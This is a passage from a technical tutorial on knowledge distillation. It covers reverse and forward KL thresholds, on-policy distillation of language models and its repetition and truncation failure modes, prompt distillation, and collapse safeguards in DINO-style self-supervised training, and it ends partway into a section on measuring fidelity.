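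Others have found larger gaps. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) distilled three pairs of models on instructions and answers. Replacing the forward KL with the reverse KL raised the average ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 22.90 to 26.71 for a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, but only from 20.91 to 21.07 for an OPT student with 1.3 billion.

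### The constant student under the reverse KL

The threshold set by the best constant student also depends on the direction. For the forward KL it is the teacher information, and the best constant student outputs the average label. For the reverse KL, a student that outputs q for every input has the expected loss

$$\mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_x) = \sum_k q(k) \log q(k) - \sum_k q(k)\, \mathbb{E}_x \log p_x(k)$$

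The labels enter only through the average of their logarithms. Let $g(k) = \exp(\mathbb{E}_x \log p_x(k))$, the geometric mean of the labels for class k, and let Z be the sum of g(k) over the classes. Dividing g by Z turns it into a distribution, and the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_x) = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, g/Z) - \log Z$$

The first term is zero when q equals g/Z, so the lowest loss of a constant student is −log Z. For the labels (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both geometric means are √0.09 = 0.3, so Z is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.51 nats, compared with 0.37 nats for the forward KL. The best constant output is (0.5, 0.5) for both divergences.

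With the dominant-class labels from earlier, where the teacher gives (0.99, 0.01) on 99% of the inputs and (0.01, 0.99) on the rest, the thresholds are 0.045 nats for the reverse KL and 0.041 for the forward KL. The best constant student under the reverse KL gives the rare class a probability of 1.1%, compared with the teacher's average of 2.0%, so here too the reverse KL concentrates the student's probability on the common class.

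The forward threshold cannot exceed log K, but the reverse threshold has no upper limit. If the two opposite labels are (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9999), the forward threshold is 0.69 nats and the reverse threshold is 3.91. The loss and the threshold must therefore use the same direction of KL. A student with a reverse-KL loss of 2 nats does better than a constant student, but would appear to do worse if its loss were compared with the forward threshold. Estimating the reverse threshold takes a running sum of the teacher's log-probabilities instead of its probabilities.

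For language models, a constant student, which gives the same next-token probabilities after every text, is a weak baseline. Any pretrained student does far better before distillation begins, so the student's starting loss is a more useful threshold.

### Training on the student's own text

If the student trains only on text by others, it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from whatever it has just written, and one odd token can lead to text unlike anything in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by training on the student's text:

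1. Draw a batch of prompts, for example 64 mathematics problems.
2. Let the current student write a response to each one.
3. Run the teacher on the same prompts and responses. The teacher writes nothing and only returns its next-token distribution at each position of the student's text.
4. Compute the reverse KL between the two models at every position the student wrote, and average.
5. Update the student by gradient descent, treating the responses as fixed.
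6. Discard the responses and return to step 1 with the updated student.

Step 4 requires a lot of computation when done over the whole vocabulary. A lighter version uses only the token $y_t$ that the student wrote, and raises or lowers its probability according to $\log(p_t(y_t)/q_t(y_t))$. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.3, the log ratio is −0.69, and the update makes the token less likely. Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the sampled-token gradient equals the full-vocabulary gradient on average, but carries much less information per position.

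This update has the form of reinforcement learning, with the teacher's log-probability as the reward and a bonus for high student entropy. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to explain the method's successes and failures.

### From MiniLLM to current practice

Training language models on their own generated text with a teacher's supervision goes back at least to Lin and colleagues in 2020. Two 2024 conference papers gave the method its present form. In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues used a method from reinforcement learning to minimise the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole texts. In generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), Agarwal and colleagues compared next-token distributions on the student's text and let the user choose both the divergence and the mixture of training texts.

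By 2026 several makers of large open-weight models had adopted on-policy distillation. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. DeepSeek-V4 also uses the method, to merge specialist models, as described in the first section.

Distillation can raise a student's accuracy substantially. Meng and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, into smaller models. The teacher's accuracy averaged 47.7% over seven mathematics benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter student improved from 21.8% to 40.7% with sampled tokens and to 45.1% with their improved loss. A 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 17.7% to only 28.9%.

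It is less clear how much of such gains comes from the student's own text. Using the same Llama pair, Luong and colleagues raised the reverse-KL score from 26.71 to 27.07 by moving from a fixed data set to the student's text. Switching from the forward to the reverse KL on the student's text raised the score from 23.51 to 27.07, a gain about ten times as large.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, tested the choice of text on coding agents, which repair software by running commands over many steps. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 27-billion-parameter teacher's attempts lowered its success rate on three benchmarks by 1.4 to 3.1 points, while distilling on the student's own attempts raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The difference may not be due to the text alone, because the fine-tuning used the teacher's tokens as hard labels. He and colleagues also distilled on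 attempts that the student had written once, before training began. This cut the computing time by 59% and improved the student by 0.6 to 5.8 points, so the text does not have to come from the current version of the student.

The teacher matters at least as much as the direction of the divergence or the choice of text. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran seven teacher-student pairs for 200 updates each.

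| Student and task | Teacher | Loss at the start | Lowest loss | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | the same model after reinforcement learning | 0.120 | 0.001 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 0.136 | 0.081 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 0.263 | 0.092 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 14.3% |
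| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | the same model after reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.017 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | Skywork-7B | 0.210 | 0.131 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 15.6% |

Students got close to their teacher when it had started as a copy of them. With larger teachers, the loss stopped falling early, and the measured gradients weakened while most of the loss remained. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why. The table also shows that a loss means little without its starting value. With one teacher, the Qwen3-1.7B student's loss never fell below 0.092, yet the student gained 22.8 points of accuracy. With the other, its loss was 0.099 before training began.

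Cui and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train two students, each from a version of itself that had been trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation made the students far more likely to solve competition problems on a single attempt, but every problem they could solve was one they could already solve before distillation, given up to 1,024 attempts. Because each teacher was derived from its student, this may not hold for a teacher with different training.

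### When the student's text makes matching easy

On a fixed data set, a student can lower its loss only by predicting more like the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, so the text changes too, and some texts are much easier to match than others. Once a phrase has appeared many times in a row, almost any language model predicts that it will appear again.

Yu and colleagues observed students getting stuck in loops of repeated text. One repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times after a mathematics answer. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% over training. When they placed 16 repetitions of a looping phrase before the same continuation, the KL between student and teacher fell 63-fold. When the teacher continued from the loop, it also kept repeating in 93% of cases.

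This can greatly distort the average. Suppose a student writes a 1,000-token response with a mean loss of 0.2 nats. After further training, it writes 200 tokens with the same mean loss and then loops for 8,000 tokens at 0.0004 nats, the median that Yu and colleagues report for one such loop. The average loss falls from 0.2 to about 0.005 nats, although the student matches the teacher no better on the tokens before the loop.

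The update treats the responses as fixed, so it does not directly reward a student for moving to easy text. The drift seems to come from the scores within the responses. Cui and colleagues measured these scores for a Qwen3-4B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B student. Before training, the responses with the highest scores, relative to the student's probabilities, were the overlong and repetitive ones. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit 2.1% of the time and never produced severe repetition. The loss curve looked as smooth as that of a successful run.

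Accuracy would not have given a clear warning either, since it rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Response length, the share of responses that reach the length limit and the share that repeat themselves are easy to log. Cui and colleagues raised average accuracy by 3.08 points by leaving out of the loss any response that reached the limit. They also avoided the collapse by first fine-tuning the student on ordinary examples.

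Yu and colleagues instead dropped the positions where the two models already agreed. Training on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy only from 6.87% to 7.18%, while training on the 20% where they agreed least raised it to 14.58%.

### How the reverse KL makes students overconfident

The concentration in the two-city example also occurs at single positions. Luong and colleagues explained it in April 2026 by splitting the reverse KL into a part for the target token m and a part for all the others:

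$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{KL}(\tilde q_m \,\|\, \tilde p_m) + (1 - q_m)\, D_{KL}(\hat q \,\|\, \hat p)$$

Here $\tilde q_m = (q_m, 1 - q_m)$ holds the student's probabilities for the target and for all other tokens combined, and $\hat q$ is the student's distribution over those other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The teacher's versions are $\tilde p_m$ and $\hat p$. If the student ranks the other tokens badly, it can lower the loss without fixing the ranking by raising $q_m$, which shrinks the weight $1 - q_m$ on its errors.

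Take the soft label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, fox and dog, and a student that outputs (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The student matches the teacher's probability for cat, so the forward KL has zero gradient for the cat logit. The reverse KL has a gradient of −0.7 × 0.3 × 0.231 = −0.049, so a training step raises the cat logit. If the student's ratio of fox to dog stays at 1:2, the reverse KL is lowest at a cat probability of 0.746, while the forward KL is lowest at 0.7.

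In Luong and colleagues' experiments, students trained on the reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's, while students trained on the forward KL averaged 0.75. The reverse KL students also repeated word pairs more often, with a distinct share of 0.600 compared with 0.755 for the forward KL. A second measure of diversity, which compares a model's outputs with each other, was nearly the same for both (−0.34 and −0.35).

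Their remedy replaces $1 - q_m$ with a constant, which removes the shortcut. It gave the highest average ROUGE-L for all three pairs, 0.4 to 1.4 points above the best alternative. But the share of distinct word pairs rose only from 0.601 to 0.622, which closes a small part of the gap to the forward KL, so the shortcut is probably only one cause of the lost diversity.

### Losses that score only the top K tokens

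Each soft label of a language model has over a hundred thousand entries, most of them tiny. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing full labels for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes. Practitioners therefore often keep the probabilities of only K tokens per position. This seems to lose little probability. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that 15 tokens out of 151,936 hold most of the teacher's probability at most positions, but adds that this does not show the student's generated text will be unaffected.

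The danger is that a sum over some of the tokens is no longer a KL divergence, and its minimum is no longer at the teacher's distribution. Let S be the set of scored tokens, and suppose the teacher gives them 95% of its probability. The plain truncated reverse KL is

$$\sum_{k \in S} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

A student that matches the teacher perfectly has a loss of 0. Suppose instead that the student gives every token in S the teacher's probability divided by e, about 2.718. Each logarithm is then −1, and the student's probabilities on S sum to 0.95/e = 0.35, so the loss is −0.35, the lowest possible value. The student now has 65% of its probability on tokens that the loss does not score, where the teacher has only 5%. The full reverse KL, which includes those tokens, is at least 1.32 nats.

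Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, restrict the sum to the student's most likely tokens, and *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same method with K = 256.

He and colleagues met the problem in November 2026 while distilling GLM-5.2 into GLM-4.5-Air, a coding agent with 106 billion parameters. The loss fell while the student's output became more and more repetitive. They named the likely mechanism support escape, the support being the set of scored tokens. Their loss differs slightly from the plain sum:

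$$\sum_{k \in S} \frac{q_k}{Z_S} \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}, \qquad Z_S = \sum_{k \in S} q_k$$

S holds the student's 128 most likely tokens. The weights sum to 1, but the logarithm uses the original probabilities, and training treats $Z_S$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient is therefore the plain sum's gradient divided by $Z_S$, and has the same direction. Even when the student matches the teacher perfectly, training still raises the logit of every token outside S in proportion to the student's probability for it. This effect is tiny at first if S covers nearly all the probability, and grows as probability moves to tokens outside S.

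The table compares these losses for the student that divides its scored probabilities by e, assuming it spreads the remaining probability over the unscored tokens in the teacher's proportions. Every loss is zero when the student matches the teacher perfectly.

| Loss | Value for the escaped student (nats) |
|---|---|
| full reverse KL | 1.32 |
| plain truncated sum | −0.35 |
| He and colleagues' loss | −1.00 |
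| both distributions rescaled to sum to 1 on S | 0 |
| scored tokens plus one pooled token for all the others | 1.32 |

He et al. demonstrated the effect on a constructed vocabulary of 102 tokens, using a loss that scored only two of them. Over 40 steps, the student's total probability on the other 100 tokens rose from 20% to 45.6%. The loss fell from −0.117 to −0.502, while the full reverse KL rose from 0.054 to 0.430. With the sampled-token loss, computed as its exact average, the probability on the other 100 tokens fell to 14.0% and the full reverse KL fell to 0.015.

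It is less certain that support escape caused the GLM collapse, and He and colleagues call it only a potential cause. The sampled-token loss trained the same student without repetition, which supports this explanation, but the same top-K loss improved their Qwen student, which counts against it. Zhao and colleagues also rescaled the student's weights over the top 16 tokens and left the logarithms unscaled, and their results closely matched those of a run with the full vocabulary. The repetition that Yu and Cui describe arose with sampled-token losses, so a student can get stuck repeating itself without any truncation.

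When both distributions are rescaled on S, the student can no longer lower the loss by moving probability outside S, but nothing in the loss prevents it from doing so. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give a 12-token example in which the student's probability outside S rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The rescaled loss stays at zero, while the full forward KL reaches 0.335 nats. In a real run with K = 256, the gap between student and teacher in this outside probability doubled from 0.028 to 0.057 over 500 steps, whereas it shrank slightly when the loss covered the full vocabulary. Adding a hard-label term reduced the gap about fourfold. They found that the effect was real in practice but smaller than the effect of the choice of teacher and student.

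The forward KL fails in the opposite way when the loss keeps only the teacher's top K probabilities. The student then learns those probabilities divided by their sum, here 0.95, and pushes the probabilities of all other tokens toward zero. Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters on such labels. The student trained with 12 tokens per position had a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 4.7%, compared with 0.7% for a student trained with full labels. The 12-token student also predicted text worse than a student trained without a teacher.

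Adding one token that pools the probability of all tokens outside S restores the penalty for moving probability there, as the table's last row shows. Anshumann and colleagues call it a ghost token, and with 50 scored tokens it brought the calibration error down to 0.4%. It does not teach the student how to divide the pooled probability, so they drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities. With 12 tokens per position, this did about as well as full labels.

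Meng and colleagues similarly corrected the reverse KL by adding the sampled token whenever it falls outside the top K. This improved loss took their 4-billion-parameter student to 45.1%. A top-16 loss with both distributions rescaled reached 40.7%, no better than sampled tokens alone.

### Distilling a prompt

The teacher can also be the student model with extra text in its input, such as a system prompt. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs without that text. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) traces this method to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and by Snell and colleagues in 2022. *Prompt Baking* (2024) minimises the forward KL on text that the prompted model writes, while Ye and colleagues use the reverse KL on text from the unprompted student.

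With c for the prompt and x for the user's input, the loss at position t in Ye and colleagues' version is

$$D_{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If student and teacher start from the same weights, the only difference between them is c. Where the prompt does not change the model's predictions, the loss is zero from the start, the gradient is zero, and training teaches nothing. Suppose a prompt tells a medical assistant to give doses in metric units, and the training questions are about history. The loss starts near zero and ends near zero, which looks like perfect distillation.

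The prompt usually affects the model's predictions at only a few tokens. If it changes the predictions at one token in 50, and the KL there is 2 nats, a model that ignores the prompt has an average loss of 0.04 nats. A final loss of 0.03 would then mean that the student has absorbed little of the prompt, although it looks small. Comparing the model's predictions on the training inputs with and without the prompt gives this starting loss before training.

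A large starting loss does not guarantee that the prompt teaches something useful. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) measured the KL on 600 training problems for five kinds of hint and for a reference, the teacher's template without a hint. All five hints changed the predictions much more than the reference did, but the hint with the largest KL was not the most useful for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. Much of the divergence fell on punctuation, formatting and words such as "So" and "Let", so a student could remove much of it by copying style.

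The student may also copy certainty that comes from information only the teacher has. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that adding the solution to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's input lowered the average entropy of its next-token predictions from 0.385 to 0.218. Distilling such a teacher into the model without the solution lowered the student's entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, although the student has no solution to rely on at test time.

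Ye and colleagues report the student's accuracy beside that of the untrained model and the prompted model. The prompts here contain lessons that a model drew from earlier attempts at the same kind of task.

| Task | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Student trained on the prompted model's text | Student trained on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
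| Frozen Lake (a grid game) | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

The first column shows the results of a model that ignores the prompt. The students in the last column beat the prompted model in all three tasks, whereas a perfect copy would only match it. The game results come from 128 test games, so the 6.9-point lead on Frozen Lake is about nine games and could partly be chance.

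When the teacher is a larger model with a prompt, the larger model without the prompt is also needed as a baseline. Otherwise a gain from the stronger teacher can be mistaken for a gain from the prompt. All losses should be computed on the same fixed set of texts, since a student's own text changes during training and may drift to passages where any two models agree.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) expresses a student's result as the share of the teacher's gain that it recovers, the measure that Zhao and colleagues also use:

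$$R = \frac{A_{student} - A_{untrained}}{A_{teacher} - A_{untrained}}$$

In the mathematics row, the student trained on its own text gained 5.9 points and the teacher gained 4.0, so R is 148%. On Frozen Lake R is lower, at 127%, although the student gained 32 points. A small gain by the teacher inflates R, so the accuracies should be reported with it.

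## Training against a teacher that changes with the student

In most of the methods so far, the teacher was fully trained before the student started training. Self-distillation without labels starts with no trained teacher and builds one from the student during training. This lets the student learn from unlabelled images, but the teacher's labels can lose their information while the loss looks good.

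### How DINO trains without labels

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, DINO, for pretraining image models. In its simplest form, one training step goes as follows:

1. Make two random views of each image by cropping it and changing its colours.
2. Give one view to the student and the other to the teacher, a network of the same architecture. Each returns a probability for each of K classes.
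3. Compute the cross-entropy between the teacher's soft label and the student's output, then swap the views and average the two losses.
4. Update the student by gradient descent, treating the teacher's label as a constant, so that no gradient flows through the teacher.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

The last step keeps a running average of the student:

$$\theta_{teacher} \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_{teacher} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{student}$$

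Caron and colleagues raise λ from 0.996 to 1 during training. At 0.996, the influence of any past student halves about every 173 steps.

The classes, 65,536 by default, have no names, and training determines what each one stands for. The full method also gives the student several small crops, so it might see only a cat's ear and have to match the label the teacher gave to a crop showing most of the cat. After training, users discard the class outputs and keep the features below them. The usual test is to fit a linear classifier to these features using human labels.

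### Two constant solutions with a perfect match

The cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the KL, and here both can change during training. The KL is zero if both models give the uniform distribution for every image, or if both put all their probability on the same class for every image. The gradient $q_k - p_k$ is also zero in both cases, so the loss doesn't move the student out of them. A teacher that averages such a student also gives the same output for every image.

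| Teacher's labels, K = 65,536 | Entropy of the average label | Average entropy of the labels | Teacher information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform for every image | 11.09 | 11.09 | 0 |
| the same single class for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 equal groups of images, one class each | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |

Against a fixed teacher, a student with constant output has a loss equal to the teacher information, and gradient descent can usually lower it. If the teacher changes with the student, both can end up with constant outputs, and the teacher information and the loss then fall to zero. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, trained a student to match a fixed, randomly initialised network. The student learned little but did not collapse. A linear classifier on its features had an accuracy of 18.8% on ImageNet, compared with 1.4% for the random network itself.

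Collapse can also follow a period of real learning. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to bring each image's vector close to its class's vector, while the class vectors could also move. Training accuracy rose quickly and then fell because the class vectors were moving together, even though the loss kept decreasing. In their simplified mathematical model, this happens only when the network cannot classify some examples consistently. Even a small share of such examples causes a slow collapse.

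### Tracking the threshold during training

Suppose a teacher labels two equally common images (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the student's KL loss is 0.2 nats. Later in training, the labels have drifted to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the loss is 0.015. The loss has fallen by more than 90%, but the threshold, which is the loss of the best constant student, has fallen proportionally more, from 0.368 to 0.020. The student's score has therefore dropped from 0.46 to about 0.25, and the student is now closer to a constant one.

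The entropy of the average label and the average entropy of the labels are therefore worth logging next to the loss, since their difference is the threshold. *Asymmetric Dual Self-Distillation for 3D Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the method to 3D data and plots both entropies. In a run without safeguards, the labels became uniform over 4,096 classes and their average entropy reached its maximum of 8.318 nats. The KL stayed above zero in that run, so a nonzero KL does not rule out collapse.

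Both entropies must be computed from the labels that the loss uses, after any centring or sharpening. A single batch gives too low an estimate, but the teacher changes slowly, so one can average the labels over many recent batches.

### Centring and sharpening

DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's logits. The first, centring, subtracts their running average over recent images. If every image has the logits (5, 0, 0), the average is also (5, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0), which gives a uniform label. Centring prevents one class from dominating the labels but pushes them toward uniform.

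Sharpening gives the teacher a lower temperature (0.04 to 0.07) than the student (0.1). For the logits (0.1, 0, 0), the student gives the top class a probability of 0.58, while a teacher at 0.04 gives it 0.86, so the student learns to be more confident. Sharpening prevents uniform labels, but on its own it leads the teacher to assign every input to the same class.

Centring and the teacher's lower temperature work together. When the outputs are nearly uniform, the softmax responds to small logits in proportion to 1/T. For the same logits, the teacher's label at T = 0.04 is therefore 2.5 times as far from uniform as the student's output at T = 0.1, and training moves the student towards that label. Centring removes the part of this deviation that all images share, so the part that differs between images grows.

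In practice, the temperatures have to be further apart than this calculation suggests, probably because student and teacher see different views and agree on only part of the difference. When Caron and colleagues started training with a teacher temperature above 0.06, the cross-entropy settled at log K, its value for uniform outputs. Training worked when the teacher temperature started at 0.04 and rose to 0.07 over 30 epochs. The centre also has to keep up with the teacher. Accuracy was 69.4% when the centre's running average kept 99% of its old value at each step, but 0.1%, which is chance on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, when it kept 99.9%.

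They also removed centring and sharpening one at a time. The KL went to zero both times, so the KL curve alone could not distinguish the two failures. The teacher's entropy went to zero without centring and to log K without sharpening.

### Balanced assignment, and what DINO's ablations found

Spreading each batch evenly over the classes can also stop one class from taking over. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm does this by alternately scaling the classes to have equal totals and each image's label to sum to 1. For example, if two images have the labels (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the class totals are 1.6 and 0.4. Dividing by these totals and rescaling each label gives (0.69, 0.31) and (0.37, 0.63), so the second image now belongs mainly to the second class. The teacher information rises from 0.032 to 0.054 nats. If both images had the same label, one round would make both labels uniform, so balancing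 also needs sharpening.

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) show in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* that one round of Sinkhorn–Knopp is nearly the same as centring. The main difference is that Sinkhorn–Knopp uses the current batch's average probabilities, while centring uses a running average.

This difference matters when the teacher is simply a copy of the current student. Caron and colleagues combined both kinds of teacher with three operations, with these ImageNet accuracies in percent:

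| Operation on the teacher's outputs | Teacher is a running average | Teacher is a copy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| centring | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| one round of balancing | 75.8 | 72.2 |
| Sinkhorn–Knopp | 76.0 | 71.8 |

The choice of operation hardly mattered with a running-average teacher, but centring failed completely without one. In a separate test that classified each image by its nearest neighbours, the running-average teacher reached 72.8% accuracy, and a teacher frozen for one epoch at a time reached 66.6%. The running-average teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training.

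### A predictor and a stopped gradient

Grill and colleagues' method, BYOL, uses neither centring nor sharpening. Its networks output vectors instead of class probabilities, so collapse means outputting the same vector for every image. The student has a small additional network, the predictor, which uses the student's vector z to predict the teacher's vector z'. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of z' given z, and the remaining loss is the variance of z' given z. If z is constant, the remaining loss is the full variance of z'. Discarding information from z therefore cannot lower the student's loss, for the same reason that a constant student has a loss equal to the threshold.

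This argument works only if the gradient stops at the teacher, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making z' constant. Grill and colleagues offer the argument as a hypothesis, and their ablations support it. BYOL reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% when the teacher was a copy of the student instead of a running average.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) found that the running average was not essential. Its method, SimSiam, uses the student as the teacher and reached 67.7% accuracy. When Chen and He let the gradient flow through the teacher, the loss fell almost immediately to its minimum, and accuracy was 0.1%. Grill and colleagues reached 66.5% without the running average by giving the predictor a higher learning rate, which suggests that the average mainly helps the predictor keep up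 as the student changes.

Stopping the gradient is not enough without a predictor. If there is no predictor, the teacher is the student itself, and the loss covers both orders of the two views, as in step 3 above, then stopping the gradient only halves the gradient's size. SimSiam without a predictor also had an accuracy of 0.1%. In DINO, which has other safeguards, adding a predictor lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 75.6%.

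Chen and He also describe a check for methods that output vectors. They scale each vector to length 1 and compute the standard deviation of each coordinate over many images. The standard deviation is zero if the output is constant and about 1/√d if the d-dimensional vectors are spread evenly in all directions.

### Larger models and longer training

DINO's successors keep the running-average teacher but usually replace centring with Sinkhorn–Knopp. In *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues used Sinkhorn–Knopp to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and added a small loss term, KoLeo, that spreads the features of different images apart.

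Although the model did not collapse and its image classification improved throughout training, its ability to label individual regions of an image peaked after about 200,000 steps and later fell below its early level. The features of small patches were becoming too similar to the feature for the whole image. Gram anchoring counters this by partly restoring a fixed teacher. It trains the student to keep the similarities between every pair of patches in an image that an earlier checkpoint of the teacher produced. This improved results on region-level tasks within 10,000 steps. Reference checkpoints from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 made results worse.

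*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Gram anchoring to a DINO checkpoint made a medium-sized model much better at matching the same point across views, but did not consistently do so for a larger one.

The particle-physics model *Panda* combines sharpening with Sinkhorn–Knopp. After fine-tuning on 0.1% of the labelled events, it scored 95.4 on a segmentation task, close to the 95.6 of the previous best model, which was trained on all of them. The two safeguards did not always prevent collapse when the pretraining set was very small, between 100 and 10,000 events repeated many times. *Panda*'s developers therefore regularly fitted a linear classifier to the features and, if they detected collapse, kept the checkpoint with the best score.

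A language model can enter the same loop when its teacher is the current student with extra feedback in the input. In experiments on chemistry problems, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that the entropy of the outputs collapsed with the reverse KL. Each loss of entropy in the student carried over to the next teacher. A teacher that always matched the current student could also cause the collapse, while a teacher that changed slowly counteracted it.

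### Outputs that vary but use few classes

The safeguards above mostly control the average label, which can be spread evenly across the classes even when most of them are duplicates. In DINO, each class has a weight vector, called its prototype, and the class's logit measures how well the image's feature aligns with that prototype. Two classes with the same prototype always get the same logit.

Suppose 90% of the images form one group and 10% another, and there are ten prototypes. If nine are copies that serve the large group and one serves the small group, every class receives 10% of the total probability. The average label is then uniform, with the maximum entropy of 2.303 nats, even though the model distinguishes only two groups. The teacher information, however, is only 0.325 nats, the same as for two classes with a 90/10 split. Labels in the large group have an entropy of log 9 and those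 in the small group have zero, so the average entropy is 1.978 nats, which is subtracted from 2.303.

Govindarajan and colleagues call this partial prototype collapse. They count prototypes as duplicates when the angle between them is less than about 13 degrees. One model in the DINO family had only 1,157 distinct prototypes out of 65,536. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, found 908 out of 60,000 in DINO itself. In DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, about 98% of the prototypes for whole images were duplicates, but only 16% of those for patches. When Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues trained such models, two-thirds of the prototypes were duplicates after ten epochs.

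They attribute this to training the prototypes and the network on the same loss, since moving prototypes together is an easy way to lower it. Their remedy updates the prototypes separately, as the centres of clusters in the features. This removed the duplicates, but accuracy did not always improve. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs in which many species are rare, the accuracies in percent were:

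| Method | Unchanged | With a term that pushes prototypes apart | With separately updated prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.3 | 49.0 | 36.2 |
| CARP (a related method) | 45.9 | 45.3 | 48.9 |

Arteaga and colleagues suspect that DINO needs much more tuning when all its prototypes are distinct. Counting the distinct prototypes can give a useful warning, but it cannot replace testing the features.

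### Replacing the teacher with a regulariser

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses neither a separate teacher nor a stopped gradient. The network learns to predict the vector of one view from that of another. A second loss term, SIGReg, penalizes constant outputs by pushing the vectors in a batch toward a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. The method reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer.

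SIGReg checks the distribution of the vectors by projecting them onto random lines. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that this check misses partial collapse, where the vectors vary in only some of their dimensions. In tests on batches of 256 vectors with 64 dimensions, SIGReg accepted every batch that varied in only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that varied in only 32. Adding more random lines did not help, but SIGReg detected the 48-dimensional collapse when the batch size was 1,024. The paper's replacement, PolarReg, checks the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, and it rejected all the collapsed batches that SIGReg had accepted. On ImageNet, PolarReg matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

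## Testing whether the student has learned the teacher's function

A student's outputs can vary with the input, as the checks for collapse require, and still differ from its teacher's. When the teacher is fixed, we can measure the student's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on inputs left out of training.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity has two common measures. Top-choice agreement is the share of n held-out inputs on which both models give their highest probability to the same class:

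$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_i(k) = \arg\max_k q_i(k)\big]$$

The other is the average KL, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i)$, computed at T = 1.

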